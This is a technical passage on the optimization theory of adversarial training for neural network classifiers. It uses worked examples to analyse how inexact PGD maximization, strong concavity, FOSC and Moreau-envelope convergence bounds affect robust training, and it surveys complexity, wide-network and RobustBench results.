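A small loss gap does not guarantee a nearly correct parameter gradient either. Let the adversary choose δ from S = {−1, 1}, and let g(θ, δ) = θδ, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0.01 the maximizer is δ = 1. Choosing δ = −1 instead lowers the loss from 0.01 to −0.01, a gap of 0.02. But the parameter gradient equals δ, so it is −1 instead of 1. With learning rate 0.005, a descent step using this gradient moves θ to 0.015 and raises the worst-case loss by half, while the correct gradient would move θ to 0.005 and halve the loss.

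As θ approaches zero from above, the loss gap 2θ also approaches zero, but the gradient error stays at 2. A small loss gap alone therefore does not guarantee a small gradient error, even for a function as smooth as this one. At θ = 0.01 the maximizer is unique, so φ has an ordinary gradient there and an exact maximizer would give the right direction.

The same thing can happen in a network if PGD returns a suboptimal perturbation whose parameter gradient makes an obtuse angle with the gradient at the true worst perturbation.

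The harm in the example is small, though. An adversary whose gap never exceeds 0.02 can choose the wrong sign only while |θ| is at most 0.01. Beyond that, the adversary must choose the correct sign, and the loop moves θ back toward zero. If θ starts at 0.01, the worst-case loss cannot exceed 0.01 plus the length of one step.

### A bound under strong concavity

The loss gap does control the gradient error if g is strongly concave in δ. Suppose that S is convex and that, for some μ > 0, every tangent to g in δ lies above the graph by at least μ/2 times the squared distance:

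g(θ, δ′) ≤ g(θ, δ) + (δ′ − δ)ᵀ∇_δ g(θ, δ) − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖².

Then there is only one maximizer δ\*. Set δ = δ\* and δ′ = δ̂. The middle term is now at most zero, because no move from δ\* into S can have a positive slope. It follows that

Δ ≥ (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ\*‖², and so ‖δ̂ − δ\*‖ ≤ √(2Δ/μ).

Suppose also that the parameter gradient is L-Lipschitz in δ, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in δ. By Danskin's theorem ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ\*), so

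‖∇_θ g(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ L√(2Δ/μ).

Subtracting δ²/2 from g in the last example and letting δ range over the whole interval from −1 to 1 gives g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with μ = L = 1. At θ = 0.01, the maximizer δ\* and the true gradient are both 0.01. For a gap of 0.02, the bound allows a gradient error of up to 0.2, and δ̂ = −0.19 reaches this limit. Because the bound grows with the square root of the gap, a gap a hundred times smaller reduces the allowed error only tenfold.

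The gradient at δ̂ = −0.19 still has the wrong sign. A step is certain to point downhill only if the error is smaller than the true gradient, and the bound ensures this when

Δ < μ‖∇φ(θ)‖² / (2L²).

The limit is 0.125 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.00005 at θ = 0.01. The adversary must therefore become more accurate as training approaches a minimum.

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) shows that, under strong concavity, the number of ascent steps needed to reach a gap of Δ grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, so each tenfold cut in the gap takes about the same number of extra steps.

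Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, studied another remedy, differentiating through the steps of the inner algorithm. They found that this roughly squares the error. For example, three ascent steps from zero on g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, each covering half the remaining distance to the maximizer, give δ̂ = 0.875θ. With δ̂ held fixed, the parameter gradient is 0.875θ instead of θ, an error of 12.5%. Differentiating through the steps lets δ̂ vary with θ, which gives g(θ, 0.875θ) ≈ 0.492θ², whose derivative is 0.984θ, an error of 1.6%.

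The chain-rule term that the training loop drops can correct part of the error at an approximate maximizer. Ordinary PGD does not allow this correction because its steps use the sign function.

### Why images and networks do not satisfy the assumption

A strongly concave loss has only one local maximum in the box, but Mądry and colleagues found many. Cross-entropy is also convex on each linear region of a ReLU network, which rules out strong concavity. The assumption of strong concavity fails even for logistic regression.

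A sharp maximum would also limit the gradient error, even without strong concavity. In the linear example above, the loss drops at a steady rate as δ moves away from the worst corner, so a gap of 0.001 puts δ̂ within about 0.007 of that corner in the ℓ1 norm. Near such a maximum, the gradient error shrinks in proportion to the gap, which is faster than the square-root rate under strong concavity. The guarantee weakens as a weight approaches zero, and at zero the maximizers tie. In a deep network, the guarantee fails if a distant corner has nearly the same loss.

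Sinha and colleagues obtain strong concavity by changing the problem. Their adversary has no fixed limit on δ but pays for its size, so it maximizes, for example,

g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖².

If the gradient of g in δ changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and γ > ℓ, this function is strongly concave with μ = γ − ℓ. For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), ℓ is at most ‖w‖²/4 = 1.25, so any γ above 1.25 is enough. A ReLU network has no finite ℓ, so the method needs smooth activation functions. In their theorem on long training runs, inexact maximization adds 2L²Δ/(γ − ℓ) to the bound on the average squared gradient. This term is the square of the bound derived above, and further training does not reduce it.

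However, a large γ permits only small perturbations. When Sinha and his co-authors lowered γ on MNIST to train against a larger adversary, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the data, and they conceded that their method was then a heuristic like the others. Their guarantee also does not cover a cost based on the ℓ∞ norm, because subtracting that cost does not make the loss curve downward in every direction.

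### What remains with weak convexity

A weaker statement needs no assumption about how the loss depends on δ. Suppose that g(θ, δ) + (A/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for every δ, which holds if the parameter gradient changes at a rate of at most A as θ changes. Let v = ∇_θ g(θ, δ̂). Then for every θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + vᵀ(θ′ − θ) − (A/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Since g(θ, δ̂) = φ(θ) − Δ, this gives

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + vᵀ(θ′ − θ) − (A/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² − Δ.

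With Δ = 0, the inequality says that v is a subgradient of the weakly convex function φ. With Δ > 0, v is an approximate subgradient in the sense of *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025). The gap Δ appears in the inequality as a constant error, without a square root or division by μ. Jin and colleagues measure inexactness by the loss gap in a convergence theorem for whole training runs.

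An approximate subgradient need not give a descent direction, as the reversed gradient shows. It does point away from much better parameters. If

φ(θ) − φ(θ′) > Δ + (A/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²,

the inequality implies vᵀ(θ − θ′) > 0, so a short enough step against v brings the parameters closer to θ′. For example, let A = 10 and let θ′ lie at distance 0.1 with a worst-case loss lower by 0.1. The squared term is 0.05, so the step makes progress towards θ′ as long as the gap is below 0.05. For g = θδ, A is zero, and a gap of 0.02 can mislead the loop only when φ is within 0.02 of its minimum.

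This argument covers networks with smooth activations but not ReLU networks in general. It is also hard to apply in practice, since Δ is unknown and A may be very large.

### A local maximum on a smaller set

Mądry and colleagues defended inexact maximization differently. They argued that if PGD ends at a local maximum δ̄, then δ̄ is a global maximum on some subset S′ of S. Applying Danskin's theorem to S′ then shows that the gradient at δ̄ gives a descent direction against an adversary confined to S′.

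This is correct if S′ is compact and stays fixed during the step, if g meets the theorem's smoothness conditions, and if no other maximizer in S′ has a different parameter gradient. However, S′ may be very small. Any perturbation, even a random one, is the global maximizer on the set that contains only itself. For that S′, the argument shows only that a short step lowers the loss at the perturbation used to compute the step. Mądry and his co-authors draw much the same conclusion and count it as progress towards a robust model.

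The worst-case loss over S may still rise. Take again g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2, whose worst-case loss has its minimum of 2/3 at θ = 1. At θ = 0.9 there is a local maximum at δ = 0.949, and an attack that starts at zero climbs to it. The true maximizer is δ = −2. The parameter gradient equals δ, so a step with learning rate 0.1 lowers θ to 0.805, away from the minimizer:

| Adversary's choices | Worst loss at θ = 0.9 | Worst loss at θ = 0.805 |
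|---|---|---|
| δ from 0 to 2 | 0.569 | 0.482 |
| δ from −1.85 to 2 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| δ from −2 to 2 | 0.867 | 1.056 |

Before the step, the local maximum is the global maximum on the first two sets. On the interval from −1.85 to 2, a shorter step would lower the worst loss, but this step is long enough that the loss at the left endpoint rises above the loss at the local maximum. The largest usable interval runs from −2√θ to 2, so it changes with θ. Each step may therefore lower the worst loss on a different S′, and these reductions do not add up to a reduction over S. If the attack always starts at zero and the learning rate is small, θ keeps falling until it is close to 0, where the worst-case loss is four times its minimum.

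Random starts help, but one per step is not enough in this example. At θ = 0.9, a uniformly random start leads to the local maximum with probability 74% and to δ = −2 with probability 26%. The average gradient is about 0.17, which still has the wrong sign, since the true slope of φ is −2. With short steps, θ settles near 0.69, where the worst-case loss is 1.29, almost twice the minimum. If the attack runs from two random starts and keeps the perturbation with the higher loss, θ settles at the correct value, 1.

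Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new start on the next pass through the data. The example shows that this reasoning can fail, because new starts on later passes average the gradients of good and bad maxima, while restarts within a step discard the bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes the number of restarts among the factors that determine how well adversarial training works. The example probably exaggerates the danger, though, because the local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found had losses much closer together than the example's 0.569 and 0.867.

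### Stationarity early and late in training

Wang and colleagues used FOSC to study how well PGD solves the inner problem during training. They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and sorted adversarial test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The distributions of the loss were almost the same for all step sizes, but the most robust networks had the most training examples with FOSC near zero.

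FOSC was much lower after 10 passes through the data than after 60 or 100. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong examples too early. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes, final robustness improved, and the share of examples late in training with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. This suggests that well-converged examples help late in training but not early.

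The early FOSC values may also be low because the loss is nearly flat. FOSC is proportional to the size of the loss gradient in δ, so a nearly flat loss makes it small even when the search is poor. The FGSM experiment measured robustness directly, so its result does not depend on how the FOSC values are interpreted.

Their dynamic training method applies this finding by lowering a FOSC threshold during training. PGD stops on an image once the image's FOSC falls below the threshold, which starts at 0.5 and reaches zero after 100 of the 120 passes over the training data. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The C&W attack uses a different loss from cross-entropy.

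| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Wide network, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Wide network, dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

The gains are 2 to 3 points under PGD but less than 1 point under C&W, so part of the improvement may be specific to the attack used in training.

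*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* also contains a convergence theorem. It assumes that the gradients of g are Lipschitz, that g is μ-strongly concave in δ on the box, and that the noise from random batches has bounded variance. If FOSC is at most c on every example, strong concavity gives

‖δ̂ − δ\*‖ ≤ √(c/μ),

so the gradient error is at most L√(c/μ). The theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the robust loss by a term that shrinks as training continues, plus 2L²c/μ. With L = μ = 1 and c = 0.1, this last term is 0.2, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.45. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022) uses the same criterion for training on many machines and likewise assumes that the inner solutions are accurate enough.

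For the function θδ − δ²/2 at θ = 0.01 and δ̂ = −0.19, FOSC is 0.238, which gives an upper bound of 0.49 on the gradient error. The true error is 0.2. The FOSC bound is looser than the one based on the gap, but one can compute FOSC during training.

The weak point is again the assumption of strong concavity. Wang and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues to justify it, but there the concavity comes from a penalty that the box version does not have. Without that penalty, every smooth local maximum has a FOSC of zero, including the one at δ = 0.949 that moved θ in the wrong direction. The theorem also does not explain why weak examples help early in training, because its bound only improves as c falls. The descent condition from the strongly concave case may explain part of this. It permits a large gap when the gradient is large early in training, so weak examples would do little harm then,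 but this does not explain why strong ones would hurt.

### A version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximizers

Osinenko (2025), in *Towards a constructive framework for control theory*, attempts to put approximate maximizers into Danskin's theorem itself. His framework, constructive analysis, admits only objects that an algorithm can compute to any finite precision, and exact maximizers often do not qualify. For a tolerance q > 0, let M_q(θ) be the set of all δ in S with a loss gap of at most q. His theorem assumes that g is continuously differentiable and S is compact. It makes two claims, for every direction h and every q > 0:

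φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in M_q(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ),

|φ′(θ; h) − hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ)| ≤ q for every δ in M_q(θ).

The function g(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, is a counterexample to both. At θ = 0 every δ is an exact maximizer, and φ(θ) = |θ| rises at rate 1 in the direction h = 1. At δ = −1 the slope of g in θ is −1. These rates differ by 2, so the pointwise bound fails for every q below 2.

The equality fails at θ = 0.01 in the direction h = −1, where the directional derivative of φ is −1. For q = 0.001, M_q is the interval [0.9, 1], so the formula, which takes the largest value of −δ on M_q, gives −0.9. For q = 0.02, M_q is all of [−1, 1], and the formula gives 1, which has the wrong sign.

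The mistake is in the lower bound of the proof. For a step of size t, the argument uses a perturbation whose gap is at most tq, which shrinks with the step. Osinenko then treats this perturbation as an arbitrary member of M_q, which is a larger set. The upper bound is sound:

φ′(θ; h) ≤ max over δ in M_q(θ) of hᵀ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

It also follows directly from Danskin's theorem, because M_q contains all the exact maximizers. This half is enough to show that a direction lowers the worst-case loss if it lowers the loss to first order at every near-maximizer.

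Near-maximizers can even give a better step than the exact maximizer. In the earlier example, g(θ, δ) = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, the worst-case loss at θ = (1, 0.01) is 1.02. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient at the exact maximizer raises it to 1.28. For q = 0.04, every δ is a near-maximizer, and the shortest combination of their gradients is (1, 0). A step of the same size against that vector lowers the worst-case loss to 0.92. DDi, the method of Latorre and colleagues, works similarly when its PGD runs return several near-maximizers.

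## Whether the whole training run converges

A step against the gradient computed at a PGD perturbation may raise the worst-case loss, either because several perturbations tie for the maximum or because PGD stops short of it. Many such steps can still make progress overall, as they do in convex problems. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in θ, so a general theorem can guarantee at most a nearly stationary point, where no direction lowers the loss at more than a small rate. From here on, δ denotes the perturbations of all N training images together, so φ(θ) is the robust loss on the whole training set.

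### The Moreau envelope

For a smooth function, the length of the gradient measures how close a point is to being stationary. This fails for functions with kinks. The gradient of |θ| has length 1 at θ = 0.001, although the minimum is only 0.001 away.

The Moreau envelope is a smoothed version of φ that avoids this problem:

φ_λ(θ) = min over θ′ of [φ(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2λ)].

Suppose that φ is weakly convex, so that φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex for some ℓ, and choose λ smaller than 1/ℓ. The quadratic term then outweighs any downward curvature of φ, and the bracket has exactly one minimizer, θ̂. The envelope is differentiable everywhere, even where φ has a kink, and its gradient is

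∇φ_λ(θ) = (θ − θ̂)/λ.

The Moreau envelope of |θ| equals θ²/(2λ) within a distance λ of zero and |θ| − λ/2 elsewhere. With λ = 0.5, its gradient at θ = 0.001 is 0.002, a small value that correctly indicates that the minimum is near.

In general, θ̂ minimizes the bracket, so the slope of φ at θ̂ balances the slope of the quadratic term, and (θ − θ̂)/λ is a subgradient of φ at θ̂. If the envelope's gradient at θ has length τ, then θ̂ is at distance λτ from θ, and φ has a subgradient of length τ at θ̂. From θ̂, φ decreases at a rate of at most τ in any direction. So a small envelope gradient means θ is close to a nearly stationary point, even if φ is steep at θ. That point could still be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

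### Gradient descent with an approximate maximizer

Jin and colleagues analysed the training loop with an oracle in place of PGD. For any θ, the oracle returns a perturbation whose loss gap is at most Δ. Each step moves θₜ against vₜ = ∇_θ g(θₜ, δₜ) with step size η, and after the last step the algorithm returns one of θ₀, …, θ_T at random. The theorem assumes that g changes at a rate of at most L, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ as θ and δ vary together. If η = γ/√(T+1) for some constant γ > 0, the returned point θ̄ satisfies

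E‖∇φ_λ(θ̄)‖² ≤ 2[φ_λ(θ₀) − min φ + ℓL²γ²] / (γ√(T+1)) + 4ℓΔ, with λ = 1/(2ℓ).

The first term shrinks as 1/√T. The second is an error floor that more training does not lower.

The proof follows the envelope through a single step. Let θ̂ₜ be the minimizer in the definition of φ_λ(θₜ). It is also a candidate in the definition of φ_λ(θₜ₊₁), so

φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ φ(θ̂ₜ) + ℓ‖θ̂ₜ − θₜ + ηvₜ‖² ≤ φ_λ(θₜ) + 2ηℓ vₜᵀ(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) + η²ℓL².

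The gradient at an approximate maximizer is an approximate subgradient, which gives

vₜᵀ(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) ≤ φ(θ̂ₜ) − φ(θₜ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ̂ₜ − θₜ‖² + Δ.

The bracket that θ̂ₜ minimizes is strongly convex, so the right side is at most Δ − ℓ‖θ̂ₜ − θₜ‖², which equals Δ − ‖∇φ_λ(θₜ)‖²/(4ℓ). Substituting this into the first line shows that

φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ φ_λ(θₜ) − (η/2)‖∇φ_λ(θₜ)‖² + 2ηℓΔ + η²ℓL².

Adding these inequalities over all steps and dividing by η(T+1)/2 gives the theorem.

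This argument needs no descent direction for φ, so it doesn't need the extra gradients that DDi computes. The envelope can fall on a step that raises the loss. For φ(θ) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂|, the step from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.2) raises the loss from 1 to 1.3 but lowers the envelope with λ = 1/4 from 0.875 to 0.855.

The proof also works with random batches, as long as the squared length of the batch gradient is at most L² on average. Δ enters each step linearly, so the bound depends only on the average gap over images and steps. If PGD finds the exact maximum on 95% of images and falls short by 0.2 on the other 5%, the average gap is 0.01.

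### The size of the error floor

The theorem bounds the gradient's squared length, so the floor on the length itself is 2√(ℓΔ). The nearly stationary point is then within √(Δ/ℓ) of the returned parameters.

| ℓ | Gap Δ | Floor 4ℓΔ | Gradient length | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 40 | 6.3 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
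| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

The envelope's gradient is a subgradient of φ, so its length is at most L. When 2√(ℓΔ) exceeds L, the theorem is true but guarantees nothing beyond this. This happens in the example g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, where an attack that always starts at zero drives θ towards 0, far from the minimizer at 1. Near θ = 0 the gap is about 8/3 and ℓ is about 4.2, so 2√(ℓΔ) is about 6.7, while the slope of φ never exceeds 2.

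The first term can also take a long time to shrink. An untrained ten-class network that gives every label the same probability has a loss of 2.30. With ℓ = L = 1 and the best γ, the first term is then at most 6.07/√(T+1), which falls to 0.04 after about 23,000 steps. That is 59 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, a realistic length for a training run. But with ℓ = 100, reaching 0.04 takes a hundred times as many steps, and ℓ is probably large for a deep network.

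ReLU networks have no finite smoothness constant ℓ, so the theorem covers only smooth activations. Pauwels's theorem covers ReLUs, but it assumes exact maximizers and gives no convergence rate.

### Faster methods for losses concave in δ

The theorem gives the number of oracle calls but not the computation each call takes. If g is concave in δ, gradient ascent can act as the oracle, and one can count gradient evaluations instead. The simplest method takes one descent step in θ and one ascent step in δ at each iteration. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) analyzes this method with a much smaller learning rate for θ. For smooth losses that are concave in δ, the method reaches an envelope gradient of length τ after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/τ⁶, or 1/τ⁸ with random batches. Strong concavity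 in δ reduces these to 1/τ² and 1/τ⁴.

In the concave case, work from 2026 shows that the 1/τ³ rate of Zhang, Xu and So is the best possible with exact gradients for a broad class of methods. In September, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved lower bounds of 1/τ³ for exact gradients and 1/τ⁶ for noisy ones. At τ = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are a million and a trillion. Both bounds apply to methods that move only along coordinates revealed by earlier gradients. A month later, Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, extended the 1/τ³ bound to every deterministic method that uses function values and gradients. They also gave an algorithm that attains it without the logarithmic factors of earlier methods.

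Pan and colleagues also show that it takes fewer evaluations to find a pair (θ, δ) at which each player's own gradient is nearly zero, allowing for the constraints. The optimal number is proportional to 1/τ^(5/2), which is 100,000 at τ = 0.01. But without concavity, such a pair can be the wrong target, as (0, 0) is in the example θδ − δ³/3.

All the upper bounds in these three papers require concavity in δ, which a deep network's loss lacks. The lower bounds still hold when concavity is not assumed, because the larger class of problems includes the concave ones.

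### Hardness without concavity

A pair (θ, δ) is stationary if neither player can improve its own loss at a rate above τ by moving alone within its constraints. For the adversary, this essentially means that FOSC is small. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved that any algorithm using only values and gradients of g needs, in the worst case, exponentially many queries in the dimension or in 1/τ to find a stationary pair. They also proved that the problem is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD, such as finding a fixed point of a continuous map, always have a solution, but no known algorithm solves all of them quickly in every case.

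Their proof relies on constraints that tie the players together, for instance by forcing some coordinates of δ to stay close to the corresponding coordinates of θ. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with such constraints the problem is PPAD-hard even when the loss is linear in each player's variables separately. In adversarial training, S doesn't depend on θ, so neither result applies.

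In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues closed this gap in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*. In their theorem, θ and δ each range over their own box, and the loss and its gradient are Lipschitz. The number of queries needed still grows exponentially with the dimension, even if τ shrinks only as a power of the dimension. To prove this, they build a smooth loss whose stationary pairs encode the solution to a discrete fixed-point problem with a known exponential lower bound. The bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries.

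The theorem describes the worst case over a broad class of losses, and the losses of trained networks may be much easier. It also concerns stationary pairs, while the theorem by Jin and colleagues concerns nearly stationary points of φ. With an exact maximization oracle, finding such a point takes only about 1/τ⁴ calls, with or without concavity. The difficulty is then in implementing the oracle, because exact maximization over a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

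### Small perturbation sets

If S is small enough, the problem becomes tractable again. Ostrovskii and colleagues replace g with its degree-k Taylor polynomial in δ around a point in S. They prove that a nearly stationary point of the simplified problem is also nearly stationary for the original if the Euclidean diameter of S is at most a constant times τ^(2/(k+1)) for k ≥ 1, or τ for k = 0. They also show that these limits are close to the best possible.

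At k = 0 the polynomial doesn't depend on δ, so the simplified problem is ordinary training. This works when S is small enough. If the parameter gradient changes at a rate of at most μ as δ changes, the gradients at any two points of S differ by at most μ times the diameter of S. When that product is below τ, the adversary's choice of δ makes no difference at the chosen tolerance. At k = 1 the polynomial is linear in δ, and its maximizer over the ℓ∞ ball is the FGSM perturbation. The permitted diameter still grows only in proportion to τ. At k = 2 the diameter grows as τ^(2/3), but S must be a Euclidean ball, and the bound on the number of steps rises from 1/τ² to 1/τ^(13/3).

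Adversarial training is one of the intended applications, because perturbations must be small to go unnoticed. But a box can be small in every coordinate and still have a large diameter. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, each side has length 0.063, and the diagonal across 3,072 coordinates has length 3.5. If every constant in the bound were 1, the linear version would require τ to be at least 1.7, which is a loose tolerance. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 also gives a network almost no robustness to PGD, so the adversary's effect is clearly not negligible.

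### Wide networks

Another group of results covers less general losses and applies to very wide networks. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, consider a ReLU network with H layers of m units each. They train only the middle layers and, after every step, project the weights back into a small ball around their random starting values. Near those values, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so a convex loss such as cross-entropy is almost convex in θ for every fixed δ.

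Convexity allows a short argument from online learning, a field that studies decisions against an opponent who picks a new loss at each step. Suppose that g is exactly convex in θ, and let θ° be any fixed parameters. Following the squared distance from θₜ to θ° over T steps of size η gives

(1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, δₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ g(θ°, δₜ) + ‖θ₀ − θ°‖²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

Since g(θ°, δₜ) can't exceed φ(θ°), the average loss on the attacked examples is at most φ(θ°) plus two terms that become small when η is small and ηT is large. This argument doesn't use Danskin's theorem or require δₜ to be a good attack.

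Gao and colleagues allow any attack during training. They prove that, at some step, the loss under that attack is within a tolerance ν of the smallest robust loss in the ball. This does not bound the robust loss of the trained network. For example, the theorem also applies to an attack that leaves every image unchanged, and in that case it shows only that ordinary training reaches a low ordinary loss. To bound the robust loss, one has to add the gap Δ between the loss under the attack and the true maximum.

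The width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ν⁷, where R sets the radius of the ball. For H = 2, R = 1 and ν = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is more than 600 billion units per layer. For two layers with smooth activations, the required width falls to order R⁴/ν² and the projection is unnecessary. Gao and colleagues also show that the ball contains a robust network if R is large enough, but the R they obtain can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

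In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential growth for two-layer ReLU networks. They assume that inputs have length 1, that any two training inputs are at least s apart, and that the attack moves each input by at most r, where s is greater than 2r. Their regression loss is Lipschitz and is zero when the output equals the label. To find a robust network near the starting weights, they first build a sum of low-degree polynomials, one per training example. Each polynomial is close to its example's label near that example and close to zero near the others. A wide network can then approximate this sum with only small changes to its weights.

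The required width is polynomial in the input dimension and in (n/ν)^(1/κ), where n is the number of examples and κ = s(s − 2r). For random inputs of high dimension, s is about 1.22, so with r = 0.05, κ is about 1.4 and the exponent 1/κ is about 0.7. But if two examples are 0.3 apart, κ is 0.06 and the exponent is almost 17. Zhang and colleagues found very few images with such close neighbours in a sample of 500 from CIFAR-10, and suggest leaving them out of the training set. Their final bound, like that of Gao and colleagues, is on the loss under the training attack.

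### A proof that includes PGD

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove that the attack itself works for two-class problems and two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which compute max(αz, z) for some α between 0 and 1. The network may have any width and any bounded starting weights, and only the first layer is trained. The data must be linearly separable with a margin M larger than the attack radius r, measured in Euclidean length.

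Mianjy and Arora also change the loss that the adversary maximizes. If z is the network's score for the correct class, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−z)). Their adversary maximizes the reflected loss −log(1 + exp(z)). Both losses decrease as z increases, so the same perturbations maximize both, and the change affects only the length of the attack's gradient. At z = 2, the factor multiplying the gradient of z is 0.12 for the usual loss and 0.88 for the reflected one, and at z = −2 the two values are swapped. The reflected attack therefore takes long steps while the network still classifies the example correctly. The change matters because they use plain gradient steps. PGD with sign steps would behave identically under either loss.

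Under these conditions, PGD finds a nearly optimal attack whenever some attack makes the network wrong by a large enough margin. Training takes on the order of 1/((M − r)²τ²) steps to bring the share of new examples that have such an attack below about τ. With M = 1, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this number by 25. The number of PGD steps needed in each training step grows as r²/τ and with the squared norm of the weights.

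This is a stronger conclusion than those for very wide networks, since it bounds errors on new data under the best attack. However, the data are much simpler, and Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier could already separate them robustly. The guarantee also ignores attacks that push the score below zero by less than a small threshold. Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking the fixed weights of the second layer can make this threshold as small as desired, but this shrinks every score by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change relative to the scores. That relative threshold vanishes only as α approaches 1, where the network becomes linear.

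*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves convergence to a saddle point when each player is a wide two-layer network with smooth activations and the loss is convex in one network's output and concave in the other's. Adversarial training doesn't have this form, because the perturbation passes through the trainer's own network.

### What the training curves measure

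No theorem so far covers PGD training of a deep ReLU network on images, so the main evidence is experimental. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2017, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily on both datasets. They took this as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

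The curves plot the loss at the perturbations that PGD found. If Δ(θ) is PGD's average gap, the plotted quantity is

φ(θ) − Δ(θ).

The plotted training loss can fall because the robust loss falls or because PGD gets worse at attacking the network. Suppose the plotted loss falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The robust loss may have fallen from 1.6 to 1.1, or it may have stayed at 1.6 while the gap between it and the plotted loss grew from 0.1 to 0.6.

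The second possibility does occur, at least for weak attacks. The loss on FGSM examples must have fallen steeply for the CIFAR-10 network that learned to resist only FGSM. Yet PGD made it misclassify nearly every test image, so its worst-case loss on those images was at least 0.693.

Stronger attacks on the finished network can show whether PGD training went wrong in the same way. The CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy was 50.0% under the 7-step attack used in training, so on about 4% of the test images that attack missed errors that 20 steps of PGD found. This gap is modest compared with the collapse after FGSM training, which suggests that most of the fall in the curve was a fall in φ. However, attacks can only give lower bounds on φ. To prove that φ fell, one would also need a verification method to give an upper bound late in training that is below the PGD loss from earlier on.

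Robust accuracy has risen a lot since 2017. In April 2026, the top entry for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. It is a very large network from 2024, trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000. Its errors under attack imply a robust test loss of at least 0.18, compared with at least 0.38 for the 2017 network.

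Even AutoAttack can miss errors. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same adversarially trained network. It has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.
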